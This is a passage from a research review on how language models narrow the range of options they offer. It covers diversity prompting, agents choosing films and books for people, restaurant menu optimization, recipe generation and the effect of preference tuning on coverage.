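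An older study, *Growing a Tail* (Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues, 2024), compared this kind of instruction with a higher temperature and with combining several models. The researchers collected answers between July 2023 and February 2024 from eight models, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. They asked for three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting, ten times each. The diversity prompt added "Answer from diverse perspectives" after the question. For comparison, they took the first ten replies to each question on the social network X. The table covers the six models whose temperature they could change.

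| Different answers | Historical figures | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| One model, temperature 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| One model, diversity prompt | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| One model, temperature 1 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| One model, prompt and temperature 1 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Six models pooled, temperature 0.3 | 10 | 14 |
| Six models pooled, prompt and temperature 1 | 37 | 41 |
| Ten people | 25 | 27 |

Raising the temperature helped more than the prompt, and the two together helped more than either alone. A higher temperature also doesn't require anyone to know what is missing. Unfortunately, many current models no longer let users change it.

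Pooling the six models' answers added little variety on its own. At the low temperature, the models together named ten different historical figures, but would have named about 26 if no two models had named the same one. With the prompt and the higher temperature, they named more figures than the ten people did, but only because they gave about 180 answers and the people gave about 30. The effective number of figures was still only about 18 for the models, compared with 24 for the people. However, the human sample is tiny, and people replying in a public thread may avoid repeating earlier answers.

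The new names were often of familiar kinds. The combined treatment raised the share of women among the historical figures from 17% to 30%, but nearly all the television series were in English whatever the researchers tried. In the two models they could use only through a chat window, the diversity prompts raised the share of non-Western figures from zero to 2–3%.

### Adding random words

A model told to "be unusual" can keep giving the same reply, because the instruction is the same every time. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* (Luo, King and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead changes the prompt at random. The method is for long searches, such as looking for a research topic, in which a person wants to see hundreds of possibilities before choosing.

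The *recoding-decoding* method puts a random common noun before the request and starts each new sentence with a few random letters, which the model has to continue. In the paper's example, a model asked for a world history book topic might suggest pasta and the Silk Road when given the noun "food" and the letters "Pas", or Tibetan sky burials when given "sky" and "Tib". A second request corrects the grammar, which doubles the cost.

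Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields 1,000 times. Ordinary requests produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America. Recoding-decoding produced 1,307, including many in Asia and Africa, after the researchers removed the 2% of answers that were irrelevant.

That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because few people would send an identical request 1,000 times without asking for something new. The appendix to Luo and colleagues' paper compares the method with more realistic alternatives on 50 brainstorming topics, using GPT-3.5. A language model judged how much pairs of outputs differed, reported here on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether each output was at least partly relevant.

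| Method | Difference between outputs | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Same request every time | 0.64 | 99.7% |
| Adding "Think outside the box" | 0.67 | 99.5% |
| Adding one of 50 such phrases | 0.81 | 86.5% |
| Temperature of 1.6 | 0.81 | 92.0% |
| "Generate 5 more ideas", with earlier ideas shown | 0.91 | 98.1% |
| Recoding-decoding | 0.94 | 99.7% |

Using one fixed phrase had almost no effect. Varying the phrase helped, but about one output in seven was irrelevant. Asking for more ideas in the same chat came close to the full recoding-decoding method. However, the average difference between pairs rises slowly once variety is high, so the small gap could hide a larger one in the number of distinct ideas. Luo and colleagues plotted that number over 50 rounds for one topic, and recoding-decoding stayed ahead of every alternative. Their project page now describes the overall result as two to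 three times the sustained diversity of ordinary models, which is far less than the battlefields example suggests.

Asking a model for more ideas and adding random words to the prompt both produce new options, but random words also make the options differ from person to person. Two people who keep asking for more may get the same ideas in the same order, as happened with the exclusion lists that Kirsten and colleagues used.

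We don't know whether people want the extra ideas. Luo and colleagues deliberately didn't measure quality, because existing measures favour mainstream ideas. For example, a reward model gave "The Enlightenment in Europe" ten out of ten as a book topic and a Tibetan sky burial two. Those scores are a good reason to distrust the reward model, but without a quality measure, users have to sort through long lists, such as one of 1,307 battlefields, themselves.

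### New numbers, same exercises

More varied text can still contain the same kinds of options. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 1,477 human-written mathematics problems from a school curriculum and 3,021 comments that experienced teachers had written on pupils' essays. The models wrote problems for the same units and comments on the same essays.

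The researchers tested verbalized sampling and a prompt asking for 20 responses that "represent diverse instructional values". To see how much of the new variety was superficial, they also replaced names and numbers in the mathematics problems with placeholders. For GPT-5.2, verbalized sampling lowered Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, from 0.85 to 0.52, closer to the 0.39 for human-written problems. With placeholders, the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.72, so about half of the improvement came from changing names and numbers. Results were mixed on the two smallest models (7 and 8 billion parameters), where verbalized sampling sometimes made the wording more repetitive.

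The researchers also sorted the problems by what pupils had to do. About 49% of the human problems required a calculation, compared with 81% of those that models wrote under ordinary prompts. The diversity prompts lowered this to 64%, about halfway to the human level, so they changed more than surface details. But they hardly changed the share of the rarest kinds, which involved analysing someone's reasoning or connecting two representations and each made up less than 1% under ordinary prompts. In the essay comments, the prompts only slightly reduced the excess of mechanical corrections.

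Fine-tuning two small models on the human materials didn't solve the problem either. Calculations and constructions, such as drawing a graph, still made up 96% of their acceptable mathematics problems. Human examples restored variety in the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, but this result suggests they won't always do so.

A two-step prompt had better results on a different task, writing Python exercises. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, had models first explore ideas freely and then fit them to the requirements of an exercise. This produced about 1.6 times as many distinct, useful exercises as other prompts.

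Neither prompt that Tan and colleagues tested named the missing kinds of problem. Jain and colleagues got better results when they specified what should vary, so a teacher could try requesting one problem of each kind, but only if they already know which kinds exist.

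## Do generated menus leave out what people want?

Generated menus leave out what some people want. Models seldom offer certain answers that many people choose when they see them, and a model that picks for strangers picks much more popular things than the strangers pick for themselves. But no published study appears to show that post-training caused these gaps.

### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing. Two answers came from opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3. The scale ran either from traditional and religious values to secular ones, or from economic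 and physical security to self-expression. People in every country differed widely in which answers they picked.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. In English, every model leaned towards the secular and self-expressive ends. Only 41% of people had average scores within the range the models reached.

Four answers sampled from one model are similar to a menu. On average across the models, only 15% of these sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed security. When the prompt instead asked for four responses that "represent diverse values", without naming the values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. So the models could write these answers but usually didn't by default.

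The other 59% of people aren't necessarily dissatisfied, since someone who picks the more traditional answer when it is available may still be happy with a secular packing list. The missing answers matter more for later training, because annotators can vote only for what they see. If no candidate menu contains mujaddara, preference tuning can't learn that some people want it. When the researchers tried to steer models towards each end of the scales, four standard methods worked poorly with ordinary candidate answers, even when those came from 21 models. All four worked much better with the deliberately varied sets.

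### When the model does the choosing

When an AI agent buys or books something for a person, that person may never see the alternatives a menu would show. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared such agents with 348 people who used mock apps for films, books and podcasts. Each app listed 150 items, and people added 10 to 15 of them to a watchlist, basket or playlist, making 12,097 choices in all.

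Some people saw the items in random order, and others saw them in an order that ChatGPT had chosen, either for a general audience or for them personally. All the items stayed on the list, and their order had almost no effect on how unusual or varied people's choices were, so the researchers pooled the three groups.

GPT-5-mini then received the same catalogues and picked as many items as each person had. The generic agent received no information about the person. One personalized agent received a 20-line profile that another model had written from the person's messages to ChatGPT. A second personalized agent received the items the person had already picked and had to choose more.

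*Distinctiveness* is the reverse of popularity, which the researchers measured with outside data such as the number of ratings on Goodreads. They measured diversity by the entropy of the categories and the embedding distance between the items' descriptions. The table gives each agent's difference from people's own choices, in standard deviations.

| Agent | Distinctiveness | Variety of categories | Variety of descriptions |
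|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, all items at once | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Generic, one item at a time | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Profile from chats, all at once | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Person's earlier picks, all at once | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Person's earlier picks, one at a time | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

The generic agent chose items that were much more popular than those people chose, but spread them over more categories. A count of genres would therefore have rated its lists as more varied than people's own. Variety fell most when the agent saw the person's picks and chose one item at a time. Each choice then became part of the evidence for the next, so choosing one thriller could make the agent more likely to choose another.

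With the profile, the loss of distinctiveness disappeared and the agent's picks became more unusual than people's. This doesn't show that the agent matched each person's taste, because every figure in the table would stay the same if it swapped two people's lists. People who chose unusual items were generally no more likely than others to get unusual items from their agent. The exception was when the agent had seen their earlier picks, and then mainly when it chose everything at once.

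The catalogues limit the result too. Claude Opus helped to assemble them, so a film it left out couldn't count as anybody's preference. The choices also had no consequences, since nobody had to watch the films.

The team's other experiment used older but more natural data, the pages that 1,000 Americans had followed on Facebook. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the same person followed, so every page it rejected was one the person had liked. The researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. The generic agent favoured the more popular page, which lowered distinctiveness by 0.21 standard deviations. Personalization reduced this loss to 0.08 but narrowed the range of topics more than the generic agent did (0.31 against 0.21).

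### A restaurant without steak

Thomas, Yee and colleagues tested whole menus on diners in *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (2025). They started with 36 dishes based on popular delivery orders in Britain and wanted to cut the emissions of what people ordered by at least 75%. When they simply asked models to rewrite the menu, the models removed all the meat and satisfaction fell.

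Their better method divided the work. A model wrote 20 new vegetarian or vegan dishes and rated all 56 from 1 to 10 by "standard American omnivore taste preferences". An optimizer then chose 36 of them. With $x_i = 1$ if dish $i$ is on the menu and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{p}_i$ for its predicted rating, it solved

$$\max_x \; \sum_i \hat{p}_i x_i + \lambda\, d(x)$$

The diversity term $d(x)$ falls as the dishes become more similar, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The menu also had to meet the emissions target without using more animals, which ruled out replacing all the beef with chicken. The optimizer predicted orders on the assumption that diners would choose higher-rated dishes more often.

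About 50 people in the United States saw each menu online, chose a dish and rated their satisfaction with the options. Emissions are in kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per kilogram of food.

| Menu | Satisfaction (1–10) | Emissions | Plant-based orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.40 | 44.9 | 20% |
| Original without beef | 7.74 | 21.7 | 24% |
| o1-preview alone | 6.51 | 9.6 | 100% |
| o1-preview with optimizer | 8.44 | 8.7 | 54% |
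| The same, with plain ingredient lists for the new dishes | 7.48 | 11.1 | 36% |

The optimized menu cut emissions by 79% with almost no change in satisfaction, after adjustment for differences between the groups of participants. The new dishes made up half the menu and received 44% of the orders, so participants accepted many of them. But much of the dishes' appeal came from their descriptions, and their share of orders fell to 20% when the menu listed only ingredients. Participants rated the food without eating it, so the ratings reflect how it sounded.

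Satisfaction held up best with o1-preview. The optimized menus from the other four models scored between 7.30 and 7.77. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at predicting which of two dishes diners would order more often (73% correct, against 56% for o1-preview), but its menu had the lowest satisfaction of the five. Accurate predictions of taste therefore can't explain much of o1-preview's success.

Average satisfaction can also hold steady while people with unusual tastes become much less satisfied. If 4 of 50 diners drop from 9 to 3 because their dish is gone, the average falls by 0.48, and a rise of about half a point among the others cancels that. Even without such a rise, the experiment would probably miss the loss, because the published estimate and p-value imply a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points either way. Only 38 of the 552 participants were vegetarian or vegan, or three to four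 per menu, which is too few to report separately.

Half of the original dishes had disappeared, including all five with beef and the only one with lamb. Removing the beef alone had halved emissions, so many diners must have been ordering it. Preference removal counts a loss for every diner whose favourite was the steak, even those who were content with ramen. The restaurant removed these dishes to cut emissions, and most diners may consider that a fair exchange.

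The method does little to accommodate minority tastes. The ratings are for a typical omnivore, so a dish that a few people love and most dislike scores badly. The models were also worse at predicting vegetarian preferences. In a separate test on pairs of online recipes, Claude identified the more popular recipe 67% of the time when it contained meat and the other didn't, but only 44% of the time when the vegetarian recipe was more popular. The diversity term also did little to vary the food, because it compared strings of characters. The final menu contains two salads of roasted butternut squash, feta, pomegranate seeds and watercress under slightly different names.

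### Jamaican couscous

In *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026) compared human and generated recipes for the same dishes. They used an existing collection of human recipes for 500 dishes, with versions of each from 19 countries on average, and asked eight open models for versions from the same countries. In the paper's example, the human recipes for Jamaican couscous combine Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while the model's recipe uses mostly Jamaican ones and keeps little of the original dish.

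The researchers compared the words in each version with those in recipes from the dish's home country. Their measures build on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The measured difference between two distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as they have less in common. One measure tracks words that appear or disappear, and another tracks new combinations of words. The researchers then tested whether two countries' versions differed more when the countries were further apart in values, language, religion or geography.

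Human versions of the recipes showed this pattern. Models reproduced it for new words, where it was weakest among people, but their correlations were negligible or reversed on the two measures where it was strongest. Nearly all the models' recipes also diverged more from the human references than human recipes did, even when the request was for the home country's own version. Asking for a "traditional" recipe instead of a "creative" one made little difference.

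More divergence didn't mean a wider range of ingredients. The models mostly used ingredients found in human recipes for the dish, but they missed many that people considered essential and relied heavily on onion, garlic, salt and oil. Coverage was lowest for East Asian and South American dishes. People's coverage was nearly complete, perhaps partly because the reference list also came from human recipes.

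The generation settings may have exaggerated the divergence. The researchers applied a strong penalty for repeated tokens, which pushes a model away from words it has already used, but a recipe's instructions have to repeat the names of its ingredients. The models often failed to use the ingredients they had listed, as one would expect from such a penalty. The study also involved no diners. It used recipes posted online in English as a guide to a country's cooking, so we can only infer whether a Jamaican family would prefer the human version.

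### Should the assistant ask first?

An assistant could avoid some of these omissions by asking what the person wants, but questions take time. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, a paper from the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing, work out when a question is worth asking. In their model, a person has $n$ yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about $k$ of them, guesses the rest and gets $B$ wrong. The person's benefit is

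$$U = n - k - B$$

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess. People belong to one of two groups with opposite preferences, apart from some individual exceptions. The assistant knows how large the groups are but not who belongs to which.

Suppose a language model has to plan six dinners for a user. Of its users, 90% want meat every time and 10% never want it. Without asking the user, the best guess is meat for all six dinners, but one question would reveal which group the user is in.

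| | Meat-eaters (90%) | Vegetarians (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Ask one question | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Guessing gives the higher average, but vegetarians get six dinners they can't eat, while asking would have lowered each meat-eater's score by only one point. In this simple case, asking raises the average only if the number of dinners times the minority's share is greater than the points lost by asking. Here that product is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, so asking would raise the average if it lost only half a point. With twelve dinners, asking raises the average even if it loses a full point (11 points instead of 10.8).

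Questions are less useful when people sometimes depart from their group's usual preference. Suppose members of each group do so 10% of the time. A person who wants no meat on Monday is then as likely to be a meat-eater making an exception (0.9 × 0.1) as a member of the small group (0.1 × 0.9), so the answer doesn't improve the guesses for the other days. Without questions, meat-eaters can expect 0.6 wrong dinners and members of the small group 5.4. Guessing the majority's preference serves atypical users worst because it is wrong about nearly everything they want. Preference tuning harms the same users through a different mechanism, by amplifying majority preferences.

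The best policy changes if it is judged on inequality as well as the average score. Park and colleagues use a standard welfare function that gives extra weight to people with low scores. A mild version averages the square roots of the scores. In the dinner example, this gives 2.20 for guessing and 2.24 for asking, so asking is better. With stronger weights, the best response sometimes mixes the two groups' preferences. Extreme weight on the worst-off can reduce the number of questions again, because someone's preferences may contradict every guess, and that person gains nothing from answering the questions.

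They also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked. Each question carried a penalty of 0.3 points. Asking four questions gave the highest average benefit, but when inequality was weighted heavily, the best number rose to nine or ten. The problem is harder for real assistants because they lack the exact distribution of preferences and people differ in how tiresome they find questions.

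### Before and after tuning

Some of these studies measure what people want more directly than others. The film choices, Facebook pages, restaurant orders, sushi rankings and survey answers all come from real people, though most of those choices were hypothetical. The dish ratings in the restaurant optimizer are a model's predictions, and the recipe study infers preferences from what people in a country publish. None of these studies compares a model's menus before and after post-training.

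Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, come closest. They used questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange where people had written several answers and voted on them. They first trained two models to imitate all the answers equally, then applied DPO using pairs of those answers. In every combination of model and website, DPO improved the models' fit to people's votes, but it lowered the probability the models gave to unseen human answers and moved the models' own answers further from human ones.

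In a simpler experiment, the researchers gave some answers more weight than others during training. The models then predicted unseen human answers worse, even when the weights were random. This suggests that coverage falls because training favours some answers over others, whichever ones they are. But people may not want the kinds of answers they write. Someone who writes a curt reply on Reddit, for example, may not want one from an assistant. A fall in the average likelihood of human answers also doesn't show that any answer has disappeared.

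*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a population's prominent values reduced diversity. A Qwen model's match with one Nigerian persona, which represents a minority view, fell from 51.5 before fine-tuning to 37.6 after, but the paper singles this out as the most notable drop, so it isn't a typical result. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) compares product recommenders before and after reinforcement learning by the number of different items they rank first and by how often their top ten contain the right item. Neither measure identifies the users whose preferred products dropped out of the recommendations.

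Researchers could use the public versions of Olmo 3 from each training stage to test directly whether training removes options people want. A thousand or more people would choose a dinner from a catalogue compiled without a language model, with space to add their own dish. They would receive the meal, so that the choice was real, and would also mark every other dish they would be happy to eat. Researchers would then collect several hundred menus per request from each version and check whether they included each person's favourite and acceptable alternatives. To test whether any losses mattered in practice, they could have a second group order from the different versions' menus and report results for the least satisfied tenth as well as the average.
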